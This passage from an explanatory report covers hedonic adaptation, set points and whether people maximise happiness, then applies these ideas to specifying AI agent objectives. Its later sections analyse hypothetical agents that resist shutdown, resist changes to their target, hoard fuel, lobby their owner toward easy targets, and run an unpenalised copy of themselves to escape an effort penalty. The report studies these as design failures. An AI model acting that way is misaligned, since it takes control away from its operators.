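| Ordinary | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 pieces | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Rich | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 pieces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rich | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 60 pieces | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

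If her happiness rises evenly with the number of pieces, she can't tell which place is better. A jump in happiness at 10 pieces lets her tell in an ordinary season, but in a rich one she is certain to be happy wherever she goes. The jump then has to move to 60 pieces before her happiness can help her choose again.

Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best possible function in their model. As her perception becomes finer, the best position for the jump approaches the average result of her best option. The proof depends on the limits to both her perception and her happiness. If she could notice even the smallest difference, every function that rises with the amount of fruit would lead her to the better place. If her happiness had no upper or lower limit, it could rise so steeply that even small differences were obvious.

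Habituation follows if conditions persist. In the simplest case, last season's result is the best forecast of this season's, so it becomes the reference point, and she is happy if she does better than last time. If she always chooses well, whether she does better depends only on luck, so her average happiness is the same in a rich decade as in a poor one. In more complicated cases, the reference point is a weighted average of many past results, and she can take longer to get used to a change.

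Comparison with neighbours has a similar explanation. If everybody's results depend on the same weather, the neighbours' results help to show how much of her own success came from her choices. When conditions also persist, the reference point in the simplest case is

own last result + change in the neighbours' average

Suppose a person's income stays at 30 while her neighbours' average rises from 30 to 40. This year her reference point is 40, so she is unhappy. Next year the neighbours' average stays at 40, and her reference point goes back to 30. On this model, people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

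A cruise control reduces its error by changing the car's speed, whereas in Rayo and Becker's model the gap between result and reference point shrinks because the reference point moves to wherever the person already is. Happiness is therefore more like the error in a regulator than like the regulated variable, and nothing in the model acts to keep it steady. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) reaches a similar result for artificial agents by defining happiness in terms of how an agent's experience compares with its expectations. Once such an agent has perfectly learned a deterministic environment, its happiness is zero, however much reward the environment provides.

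In an appendix to another draft, Rayo and Becker bring the model closer to homeostasis by replacing the fixed limits with a level of happiness that is best for the body and a penalty for moving away from it. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, happiness moves away from that level in proportion to the surprise. If it grows with the fourth power, a surprise eight times as large has only twice the effect. Even in this version, happiness returns to the best level because surprises don't last, not because a controller corrects it.

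The model explains well why a pay rise soon stops feeling special. It accounts less well for long unemployment, because on this model somebody who has been out of work for five years should have come to expect it and so be about as happy as anyone else.

### Simulated agents that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether expectations and comparisons can help an agent learn. Their simulated agents moved around a grid to find food, and received

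reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expectation) + w₃ × (r − aspiration)

Here r is 1 at the food, −1 at a poisoned square and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is the value that the agent has learned to assign to its action, and the aspiration is a fixed standard that the designer chooses. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration that led to the most food. These were the average totals in two versions of a small grid:

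| What the agent's reward includes | Food stays in one place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| r alone | 1,322 | 840 |
| r minus expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| r minus aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

An aspiration helps because it makes the agent explore. If the aspiration is 0.95, every empty square the agent visits brings a reward of −0.95. The agent starts with every square valued at 0, so squares it hasn't tried soon look better than those it has. An agent rewarded only by food has no such reason to move on and finds the food mainly by accident.

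Comparisons also keep the agent from overvaluing one place. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent rewarded by r alone eventually values the food's location at 100, because it expects to keep collecting food there. The value is only 5 for an agent with an aspiration of 0.95, and 1.04 if the reward also subtracts the expectation. When the food moves, the first agent stays at the empty square for a long time before its estimate falls far enough for it to leave.

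Dubey and colleagues treat the reward as a very simple stand-in for happiness. On that assumption, the agents that found the most food were moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be content on any empty square and would probably never find the food. But an aspiration that was too high also did harm. In a larger grid, where finding food sent the agent elsewhere, some agents began to avoid the food because eating took them back to squares they had learned to dislike. Subtracting the expectation prevented this by keeping the values of those squares from falling so far.

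These results support the idea that dissatisfaction can be useful, but they support the treadmill less strongly. Subtracting the expectation made little difference when the food stayed in one place. In another version, where the food didn't move but the agent had to find it repeatedly, the totals were 385 with the expectation and 383 without it. Most of the benefit came from the fixed aspiration, which doesn't adapt. Programmers can also make agents explore in other ways, such as by rewarding novelty.

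### What happens when the change is reversed

A man loses his job, partly adapts, and then finds a similar one. He should return to his old level of happiness if his set point did not move and unemployment was holding him below it. If life without work had become his new baseline, he should rise above his old level for a while, because the job is better than what he had come to expect. On average, the Germans who found work again remained less satisfied than before, which fits neither prediction.

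Supporters of the two theories can reply that the new jobs may have been worse or less secure, so the problem may not really have ended, or that a yearly survey could miss a few happy months. But both replies need evidence about those jobs or months. For now, slow and partial adaptation describes the data best, with large differences between events and between people.

Re-centring may still explain part of it. People are meant to consider their circumstances when they rate their life satisfaction, whereas mood may depend more on recent surprises. This fits the Swedish winners quite well, because their satisfaction rose more than their happiness. Some of the adaptation may also be in how people use words. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* suggests that people might learn to call different levels "feeling happy" depending on their surroundings, so their answers could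 return to normal while their feelings did not.

There is much less evidence for a defended level. A regulator should correct happiness that is too high as well as too low, and Cummins and colleagues predict a growing downward pressure as a group's average rises above 80. Yet even after their trimming, about 16% of the answers came from people who averaged more than 90 over the decade. People work hard to escape misery, but there is little sign that they work to end a good mood, apart from any effect of mood on which activities they choose.

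## Whether people choose what makes them happiest

People may try to get as much happiness as they can even if nothing holds it near a set point. *Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people always choose what they expect to make them feel best over time. This can explain a trip to the dentist, because an hour of discomfort may prevent weeks of toothache. Somebody who knowingly accepts a less happy life to finish a novel is harder to explain.

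One alternative is that people maximise a utility function that counts other things besides happiness, so someone might accept some misery to finish writing a novel. Another is that people regulate many separate needs, such as food, rest and company, without maximising anything overall.

| | Satiation | Trade-offs | When all is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People maximise happiness | They tire of doughnuts but never have enough happiness | They give up happiness only to get more of it later | They look for ways to feel even better |
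| People maximise a broader utility function | They stop when something else is worth more | They give up some happiness for enough of something else | They work on whatever else they value |
| People regulate separate needs | They stop when they have met the need | The most pressing need tends to win | They rest, or prevent needs they can foresee |

In 1997 Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished *decision utility*, which people reveal by choosing, from *experienced utility*, the sum of how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. An evening with two hours of pleasure rated 6 out of 10 and one hour rated 3 has an experienced utility of 15. The two utilities can differ simply because people mispredict how they will feel, as when somebody chooses a party that turns out to be dull. A fair test of hedonism therefore compares what people choose with what they *expect* to make them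 happy.

### Sleep or money

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but allows only 6 hours. Most participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

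Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. A hedonist could dismiss the other 17% as slips. But if people slip equally often on both questions, the mismatches should go in both directions about equally, and for the two jobs they didn't:

| Group | Same answer to both questions | Happier with sleep, would choose money | Happier with money, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
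| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness | 75% | 23% | 1% |

People might also answer one of the questions more carelessly than the other, which would push the answers to that question towards an even split. But choices were closer to an even split than predictions of happiness in some Denver scenarios and further from it in others, so carelessness about one question can't explain the whole pattern.

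The size of the gap between choice and expected happiness depended on the decision. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of those who expected one to make them happier chose the other, with no clear direction. When they chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% thought their interests would make them happier but chose the career, and 3% did the opposite. Denver patients chose a concert over a duty more often than they expected the concert to make them happier, so people weren't always giving up happiness for duty.

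Asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the gap, because people may think they are supposed to give different answers. When each person answered only one question, the average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so about two-thirds of it remained.

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other aspects alone explained 21%, and all 12 together explained 41%. After happiness, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. The other aspects added much more in the career scenario, where they raised the share explained from 24% to 37%.

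Happiness was easily the best single predictor of what people would choose, but Benjamin and colleagues think they probably overestimated its weight. If an option has some attraction that they didn't measure, and that attraction also makes people happier, their estimate for happiness includes all of the attraction's effect on choice.

The 83% agreement also overstates the support for hedonism. Suppose a man would accept a slightly less happy life for an extra $60,000 a year but not for $10,000. If a researcher offers him only the $10,000, he picks the happier life and looks like a hedonist. Some of the Denver patients chose between an easier life with a good income and a career that would leave a legacy, at three different incomes. An average of 12% gave mismatched answers at any one income. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the easier life as its income rose, 22% gave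 mismatched answers for at least one of the three.

### What a hedonist could reply

The jobs in these scenarios were imaginary, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the result. In 2014 the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked real hospital training posts in the national matching system. The students also predicted how happy they would be in each post and rated features such as its prestige. The economists used the rankings to infer how students traded one feature against another, and did the same with the happiness predictions. The two sets of trade-offs differed substantially.

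In 2017, Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to make starker choices, between lives high in happiness but low in something else, such as income or career success, and lives that were the reverse. People mostly chose the happier life, but many preferred health to happiness. These choices were hypothetical too, but they show that the result doesn't depend on a few scenarios about jobs and students.

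A hedonist could also argue that people who choose the less happy option are making a mistake. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things they can easily count, such as money, when they choose. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, in UCLA Anderson Review, raises the possibility that scientists have instead misread what people want. Only 7% of the Cornell students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one.

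This disagreement doesn't matter for psychological hedonism, because someone who expects to be happier with more sleep but takes the money isn't choosing what she expects to make her happiest, whether or not she is being foolish. It matters more to governments that want to use happiness surveys to measure how well people's lives are going.

A better reply is that "happy" is too narrow a word, because a sense of purpose is also a good feeling and the question misses it. But a question about feelings should still predict choices better than one that invites people to consider their achievements and duties, and in Denver it did worse. Predicted happiness during a typical week disagreed with choice 17% of the time, compared with 11% for predicted life satisfaction. If "happiness" is defined to include whatever people choose, no choice could count against the theory.

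### What people do when they feel good

Most choices are much smaller than a career. For *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues used a French-language phone app to ask people at random times how happy they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. They analysed 245,006 questionnaires from 28,212 people.

The researchers compared three hypotheses about how mood affects what people do next. If people improve their mood whenever they are free to, their present mood shouldn't predict their next activity. If they attend to their mood only when it is strong, very happy people should seek pleasant activities just as very unhappy people do. The third hypothesis is that bad moods might make people seek relief, while good moods free them to do useful but unpleasant things.

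The results fitted the last hypothesis. When people's mood was 10 points lower, their odds of playing sport a few hours later were 13% higher and of going out into nature 9% higher. When their mood was 10 points higher, their odds of working later were 5% higher and of doing housework 4% higher. On a Sunday afternoon, an average person who had been very unhappy that morning had a 4.32% chance of walking in nature, compared with 2.08% for one who had been very happy. For housework, the chances were 4.43% and 5.64% respectively. *From affect to action* (2019) reports a very similar pattern in a cross-cultural follow-up.

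However, the statistical method could produce part of this pattern by itself, because the analysis held people's *later* mood constant. Suppose mood has no effect on what people do. Half of them start the afternoon with a mood of 50 and half with a mood of 60. In each group, half play sport, which raises their mood by 10, and half do chores, which leave it unchanged.

If we look only at people whose mood is 60 at the end of the afternoon, all those who started at 50 played sport and all those who started at 60 did chores. Low mood therefore seems to lead to sport and good mood to chores, although mood had no influence on what people chose.

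Taquet and colleagues checked whether including earlier mood improved their model, and it did for 20 of the 25 activities. But all the models they compared held later mood constant, so this check can't rule out the problem. Repeating the analysis without later mood would show how much of the pattern remains. Good moods also had their largest effect on queueing, which is a little odd because people rarely choose to queue, although they may choose errands that involve it.

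### Using a good mood or cooling it down

If the pattern is real, it can be interpreted in more than one way. Taquet and colleagues suggest that people give up short-term happiness to maximise their long-term welfare. In an interview with Michael Rucker, Taquet called this an interpretation of the data. In *You can't be too happy, literally*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni interprets the same study as evidence that the mind has a thermostat, with a "furnace" that cheers people up when they are sad and an "air conditioner" that brings them down when they are too happy.

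But a person who always wants to be happier could behave in the same way. Suppose that a mood of m has a cost of

(100 − m)² / 100

so that raising a low mood is worth more than raising a high one. A walk adds 10 points to her mood. Cleaning the flat takes away 5 points but brings a later benefit worth 8.

| Present mood | Value of a walk | Value of cleaning | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 − 49 = 15 | 8 − (72.25 − 64) = −0.25 | The walk |
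| 80 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 − (6.25 − 4) = 5.75 | Cleaning |

A person can clean when she is happy because a drop in mood matters less to her then, and still prefer a mood of 90 to one of 80. Her aversion to lower moods is equivalent to a drive whose set point is the top of the mood scale. She is therefore both a regulator and a maximiser, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, and her choice of chores can't show that she has a mechanism for lowering her mood when it gets too high.

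An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the chore more pleasant, for example by giving happy people a podcast to enjoy while they clean. If they clean because it is useful, the podcast should leave them at least as willing to clean. If they clean because it lowers their mood, the podcast should make them less willing.

In *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2020) measured how much people's activities stabilised their mood. People with a low average mood scored 0.63, compared with 0.96 for people with a high one. In a second dataset, people who had been depressed scored 0.03, compared with 0.68 for people who hadn't. In simulations, lower scores raised the yearly risk of a depressive episode from 3.8% to 11.8% and lengthened episodes from 2.90 to 4.19 weeks.

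This fits the idea that some people regulate their mood weakly. But depression could also weaken the regulation, since people who have been depressed may have less energy or fewer friends to see. The simulations show how much harm weak regulation would do if it causes depression, but they don't show that it does.

### The mind as a set of control systems

Mastroianni's thermostat is part of a broader view that the mind consists of many feedback loops. William Powers argued in 1973 that people act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values, much as a driver steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. "The Mind in the Wheel", a 14-part series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, presents a related theory in which each need has a "governor" that tracks it and votes on what the person does next. According to the theory, people feel happy when a governor corrects an error.

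Mastroianni supports the view with the example of sugar. People love sugar but don't eat it until they die, so he thinks they want a certain amount of it and may likewise want only a certain amount of feeling good. But a hedonist can also explain this example, because somebody who has just eaten a whole bag of sweets feels sick at the thought of another. Supporting Mastroianni's conclusion would require an example of somebody turning down a pleasure because she already felt too good.

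His other argument is that without an air conditioner, nothing would stop people's happiness from rising indefinitely. He points to mania, in which people can feel wonderful while they spend their savings or drive dangerously fast. These dangers explain why evolution would limit happiness, but they don't show that an air conditioner does the limiting. On a cold day, a heated house with no air conditioner cools down once the furnace goes off. Moods may fade in the same way, and if so, a furnace would be enough to keep them fairly steady.

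In *Re SMTM*, Steven Byrnes agrees that feedback loops are important in the brain but doubts that they explain everything Slime Mold Time Mold wants them to. It is reasonable to say that eating corrects a shortage of food. But if we also say that laughing at a joke corrects a shortage of laughter, we can invent a need to match any pleasure, and the theory becomes close to a tautology. Byrnes prefers to treat pleasure as a signal that something good is happening, and correcting an error as one important case.

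The theory also equates emotions with errors. In a working feedback loop, an error should lead to behaviour that reduces it, but Byrnes observes that angry people often look for more reasons to be angry. Mastroianni quotes the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who notices that depressed people seem to seek out depressing thoughts and suggests that their brains may be defending an extreme state, as a feverish body does when it shivers. That might explain severe depression, but it would be a strange explanation for why somebody stays angry about a parking ticket for an hour.

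Byrnes's most important objection is that needs affect choices through a reward signal, which the brain learns from and uses to compare plans, rather than by voting on actions directly. For example, he sometimes avoids drinking so that he won't need to urinate later. At that moment his bladder has no error to correct, so it is unclear why its governor would vote against drinking.

A defender could answer that governors can predict needs, as when the body clock makes mice thirsty before they sleep. But the bladder's governor would need information about traffic, long films and anything else that might keep a person from a toilet. It seems simpler to suppose that one planning system has this information and takes account of every need.

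The same disagreement arises over a person who is slightly hungry and stays on the sofa. Slime Mold Time Mold proposes a gate that blocks votes below some minimum strength. Byrnes thinks the person compares going out with staying in, and slight hunger doesn't outweigh the effort. Making the trip easier could test the two explanations. If someone won't walk to a shop for food but will take a sandwich from the next room, her hunger is strong enough to pass a fixed gate, so the gate can't explain why she stayed at home.

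If happiness comes from correcting errors, a person who is never hungry, cold or lonely should have very little of it. Slime Mold Time Mold concludes that such a person ends up depressed, but Byrnes would want to see statistics because, as he understands it, depression often follows a misfortune such as a death in the family. The theory could still be right about mild boredom, but it doesn't obviously explain depression better than other theories do.

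In Byrnes's account, the body has regulated needs, while the brain chooses between plans in a way that looks much more like maximisation. It maximises something like a learned estimate of reward. This estimate isn't the same as happiness, because he distinguishes pleasure, a momentary feeling, from happiness, a mood that may last for hours.

### Whether every choice reveals a utility function

An economist could reply that people always do what they most prefer, so all these theories describe utility maximisers. The earlier objection applies here too, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The reply becomes more interesting if we specify a utility function in advance and ask what satiation and changing needs would look like under it.

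A utility function can easily include satiation. Suppose that after eating n doughnuts, a woman values the next one at 10 − 2n. The first is worth 10 to her, the fifth 2, the sixth nothing and the tenth −8. She maximises utility by stopping after five or six. Refusing a tenth doughnut is therefore evidence against her maximising the number of doughnuts she eats, but not against her maximising utility.

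A person's preferences can also depend on their state. Byrnes points out that someone can, without contradiction, find eating a doughnut rewarding when hungry and unpleasant when full, because these are different experiences. But if an economist can invent a new state whenever the person changes their mind, a theory of state-dependent preferences predicts nothing. The economist has to choose a measure of the state, such as hours since the last meal, and then predict that the person will make the same choice whenever that measure and the options are the same.

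Choices about the future are a harder test of whether people maximise utility. Suppose two people, one hungry now and one not, choose today what they will eat next Tuesday at four o'clock, when they will be equally hungry. If they have the same tastes, predict their hunger correctly and maximise a utility function that depends on hunger at the time of eating, they should choose the same food. If the person who is hungry now regularly chooses the larger snack, her present hunger is affecting her choice of a future meal. A vote by her hunger governor would explain this directly, but a maximiser who wrongly expected to be just as hungry on Tuesday might make the same choice.

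Separate needs can also produce choices that no utility function fits. Suppose a hungry, tired and lonely woman can stay home, go to a party next door or go to a café across town. The café is best for her hunger, followed by home and then the party. Home is best for her tiredness, followed by the party and then the café. The party is best for her loneliness, followed by the café and then home. If she always picks whichever of two options is better for most of her needs, she will choose the café over home, home over the party and the party over the café.

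If she keeps choosing in this circle while her hunger, tiredness and loneliness stay the same, she isn't maximising any fixed ranking of the three places. But if she scores every option on each need and picks the one with the highest total, that total is a utility function. So a mind made up entirely of separate regulators can still maximise something, depending on how it combines them.

None of the surveys or mood studies looked for such circles, so they can't show whether people maximise a broad utility function or let their needs compete without one. They do rule out the claim that people *always* choose what they expect to make them happiest, provided that people's own predictions of happiness count as evidence. A person who skips a drink before a long journey acts before any error occurs, which a simple regulator can't do, but she may still be regulating by using a forecast.

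## What set points mean for specifying an AI agent's objective

A designer can decide whether an AI agent should be a regulator or a maximiser without settling which of the two people are. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argued in 2025 that designers should mostly build regulators. He would give an agent several target ranges to stay within instead of one total to maximise.

### The case for several targets

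He argues that many good things have a right amount. Drinking too much water, for example, upsets the fluid balance that drinking normally protects. Similarly, an agent with a target of 100 paperclips should treat 150 as a failure. This is stricter than telling an agent not to try too hard, because a lazy agent might still make 150 if that were easy.

Pihlakas also wants the targets to limit one another. If an agent spends all its resources on perfecting one variable, the others drift, and their growing errors give it a reason to correct them. Once every variable is in range, the agent has nothing left to correct and can rest. He expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt or redirect, because it has less to lose than an agent whose total score could always be higher.

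He proposes diminishing returns for useful things with no obvious upper limit, such as money, so that each extra pound adds less to the agent's score than the one before.

### Squares and logarithms

A designer can combine several targets by using the drive function from earlier as a penalty. With m = 2 and n = 1, the agent's score is minus the sum of its squared errors.

Suppose the tank of water from the start of the report holds fish, and the agent controls both the water's temperature and its oxygen level. The agent works on the larger error first, because reducing an error from 4 to 3 gains 7 points and reducing one from 1 to 0 gains only 1.

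The same arithmetic can still let one target dominate. If a faulty sensor reads the oxygen as 100 units too low, raising the reading by one unit gains 199 points. Reducing a real temperature error from 10 to 9 gains only 19, so the agent would pump in oxygen and neglect the heating. Pihlakas lists badly chosen targets among the risks of his approach, and he also worries about people who deliberately push a variable out of range to make the agent react.

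Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), compare several formulas for weighing one objective against another. In one of them, x is how much better or worse an action does on an objective than doing nothing. The agent adds up f(x) over all its objectives, where

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

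A loss of 1 on one objective scores −1.7, and a gain of 4.6 on another offsets it. A loss of 3 scores −19.1, and offsetting it would take a gain of about 194 million. The formula therefore lets the agent trade small losses for gains elsewhere but practically forbids large losses.

A designer could be stricter and judge each action only by the objective on which it does worst. But as Smith and colleagues point out, an agent with dozens of objectives would then usually do nothing, because almost any action makes something slightly worse.

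Another of their formulas subtracts the squared error on a safety target from an ordinary performance score. If the agent can earn 100 points by letting a tank's temperature drift 9 degrees from its target, it will do so, because 100 − 81 is still positive. For 10,000 points it would accept a drift of almost 100 degrees. If the reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any deviation from the set point. Diminishing returns help a lot. If the agent's score rises with ln(1 + earnings), then 100 points add only 4.6 to the score, and the agent won't accept a drift of more than about 2 degrees to get them.

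### Spare heaters

Now suppose the tank is the agent's only concern. The agent scores 1 if the water stays between 19°C and 21°C all winter and 0 otherwise, so the objective is bounded. The heater might break, so the agent's chance of success is 0.990. A backup heater would raise the chance to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. A second backup would raise it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009.

If these measures have no downside for the agent, it never stops adding them, even if the water stays at exactly 20°C. Its chance of success never quite reaches 1, so another backup always raises it a little.

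If each measure carries a penalty of 0.005, the agent installs the first backup, for a net gain of 0.004. It then stops because of the penalty rather than the set point, since a second backup would gain only 0.0009.

The bound makes it easier to find a penalty high enough to stop the agent from taking further measures. Together, those measures can add no more than 0.01 to its score, so any penalty above that stops it. No such figure exists for an agent that can always earn more. But the designer has to match the penalty to the way the agent is scored. If it gets a point for every day in the band over ten years, and its chance of being in the band on a given day is 0.990, the first backup is worth about 33 points and the fourth about 0.03. With a penalty of 0.005 per backup, it now installs four.

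The agent may also find a way around a penalty on effort. Pihlakas's critics give the example of a "lazy" AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The penalty keeps it from building a fortress around the bin itself, so it rents a server and runs a copy of itself without the penalty, and the copy builds the fortress.

In the tank example, starting such a copy counts as one measure and carries a penalty of 0.005. The copy then adds backups without limit, which raises the chance of success by almost 0.01. The net gain is almost 0.005, compared with 0.004 if the agent installs one backup itself, so the penalty that restrained the agent now gives it a reason to create an unrestrained one.

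Pihlakas replies that the original agent is responsible for whatever the copy does. If every backup the copy installs also penalises the original by 0.005, delegating stops being worthwhile. He adds that a well-designed copy would keep all of the original's targets. An agent that also has to keep the building's electricity use in range has a reason not to start something that will push it above that range. He regards set points as a necessary part of a safe design, but not sufficient.

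This is a reasonable answer, but it depends heavily on how the agent accounts for its effects. The agent has to trace what other programs do because of it, perhaps years later, and count all of it as its own doing. The other targets protect only what the designer thought to list. Pihlakas expects diminishing returns to make an agent leave the fortress and attend to something else, but an agent whose other targets are all in range has nothing else to attend to.

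### Fuel for the winter

Even if an agent needs only a limited amount of warmth, it may have an unlimited need for the means of providing it, such as fuel. A regulator that reacts only to errors never stores fuel, because there is no error while the heater is running. One that anticipates errors has a reason to store some, much as mice drink before they sleep. If it expects that deliveries might fail for a week, it needs a week's fuel, and if they might stop for good, no store is large enough.

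Pihlakas accepts that such aims can be open-ended, because an agent can gather resources ahead of time. He would give them diminishing returns. A designer could also set a range for the fuel itself, such as 10 to 30 days' supply, but the agent would then have a reason to guard the fuel, and the designer would need to limit that guarding too.

A designer could instead make the agent short-sighted. If it discounts future errors by 10% a day, an error 60 days away counts about 0.2% as much as an error today. That would prevent almost all hoarding, but it would also stop the agent from preparing in autumn for an ordinary winter.

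The agent also has a reason to protect itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off on a cold night, and that the tank is certain to leave the band if they do. Preventing the shutdown raises the agent's chance of success by about 0.05, more than five times as much as the first backup heater does. The agent is therefore not easy to interrupt, even when the water is at 20°C. Pihlakas's claim is more convincing for tasks that stay finished. As he points out, once the customer has collected 100 paperclips, it doesn't matter how many remain in the bin.

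If the designer counted any night when the agent is off as a success, an agent with a failing heater would gain by getting itself switched off.

### Changing the agent's target

The owner buys new fish that need water at 15°C. If the agent judges the future by its present target of 20°C, resetting the target to 15°C will bring a squared error of 25 every day, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. A correction of one degree would bring a squared error of only 1. With squared errors, the agent therefore has more reason to resist correction the further its original target was from the right one.

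Alternatively, the agent could judge each day by that day's target. It then has no reason to resist the owner, but it does have a reason to seek easy targets. In a cellar that is always at 15°C, a target of 15°C needs no heating, so the agent might encourage her to buy cold-water fish.

So the designer has to say who may change the target and forbid the agent to influence that person's decision. The second rule is hard to write because the agent ought to tell the owner that heating the tank is expensive, and it isn't obvious how often it can mention this before it is lobbying her.

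### Settling for less than the best

Other researchers have tried to restrain agents without giving them set points. To compare their designs, suppose the agent can choose among four plans for the tank and is not penalised for effort. The last plan keeps everyone out, not only vandals.

| Plan | Chance of staying in the band | How often human operators choose it | How often a quantilizer chooses it |
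|---|---|---|---|
| One heater | 0.990 | 70% | 0% |
| One backup | 0.999 | 25% | 50% |
| Two backups | 0.9999 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Two backups, and lock everybody out of the building | 0.99999 | 0.1% | 1% |

A *satisficer* looks for an option that is good enough, rather than the best one. Herbert Simon proposed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He doubted that people could compare every option, as economists assumed. His example is a man selling his house who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may come one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

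Simon scored satisfactory outcomes as 1 and unsatisfactory ones as 0, as the tank agent does. His rule was to find an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. No plan for the tank qualifies, because every heater can break, so a satisficer needs a threshold for the chance of success. If the threshold is 0.995, the last three plans are good enough.

An earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) suggests that people take the first satisfactory option they find. That rule would be worrying for the tank, because an agent that happened to consider the locks first would choose them. The draft also suggests that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. This seems right for somebody selling a house, but a very capable agent finds good options easily, so its standard would keep rising until it behaved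 much like a maximiser.

A satisficer may have a more direct reason to become a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is only to reach some level of expected utility. If the agent can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach that level, since a maximiser never chooses an option with lower expected utility than another available option.

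A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example of a satisficer who has a reason to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show decided by a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. She can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, because she would then wait for the 10 and her expectation would rise to 9.

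Another reader objected that the problem disappears if having more than 9 paperclips is worth nothing extra to her, because she then gains nothing from the change. That is true, but she also loses nothing, so she has no reason not to change. An agent that counts too many paperclips as a failure has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, which supports Pihlakas's stricter version of a target. But it could still come to maximise its chance of hitting the target, as the agent with the endless backup heaters does.

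Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is an agent that chooses from a distribution of actions specified by the designer, such as the plans that human operators ordinarily choose. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of the distribution, for example the top 10%. In the table, the top 10% consists of all the operators who would use the locks, all those who would use two backups, and a fifth of those who would use one backup.

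The operators lock everybody out once in a thousand times, and the quantilizer does so once in a hundred. This illustrates a guarantee explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked. Choosing from the top 10% can raise the expected harm to at most 10 times what it would be if the agent imitated the distribution, and choosing from the top 1% can raise it to at most 100 times. Neither a satisficer nor a set of target ranges can offer this guarantee, which holds even for harms that the designer didn't think of.

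Quantilizers also handle delegation better. Building a maximiser is an effective way to satisfy a threshold, but if people hardly ever build one, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. However, "at most 10 times" is reassuring only if people very rarely do the harmful thing. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and repetition weakens the protection here too. If the operators chose a new plan every day for 100 days, they would have about a 10% chance of locking everybody out at least once, compared with 63% for the quantilizer.

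SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, gives the agent an *aspiration*, such as an expected result that should equal a particular value. If the aspiration is a 0.995 chance of staying in the band, the agent can install one backup with a probability of 5/9 and none otherwise, since

4/9 × 0.990 + 5/9 × 0.999 = 0.995

The project proves that an agent can meet any aspiration between the lowest and highest expected results available to it, if its model of the world is correct. The algorithm picks one action that would fall short and one that would overshoot, randomises between them so that the expected result matches the aspiration, and then adjusts the aspiration for the next step.

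The average alone does not make this safe, because choosing at random between one heater and the locked building, at about even odds, also gives an average of 0.995. SatisfIA's own cautionary example is an agent tasked with restoring the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could meet its aspiration exactly by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

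Many policies can meet an aspiration, which leaves room to choose a safe one. But somebody has to define "safe", and simple definitions can fail. In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule that kept it near the middle of what was still possible made it pick six on each of the first two days. A rule against extreme daily amounts made it pick none for four days, so it had to pick six on each of the last two. When the project combined the two rules, the agent still picked six on the first day. The project attributes these failures to the rules looking only one step ahead, and is developing others that look further.

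An exact aspiration also suits a fish tank poorly, because the agent would have to reject an improvement to 0.999 even if it had no drawbacks. SatisfIA therefore also allows ranges. If the top of the range is the best attainable result, the agent becomes a kind of satisficer. The project says that an agent might still cause others to maximise on its behalf, and leaves that problem for later.

### Learning what a hungry person wants

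All these designs assume the designer knows the target, but an agent that serves people often has to learn it from their choices and reactions. Suppose a person's first portion of food is worth +300 to her, the second +100 and the third −100, as in the earlier example of an animal with a deficit of 20. An observer who assumes that food has a fixed value takes the average, +100 a portion, and keeps serving, even though the fourth portion is worth −300 to her.

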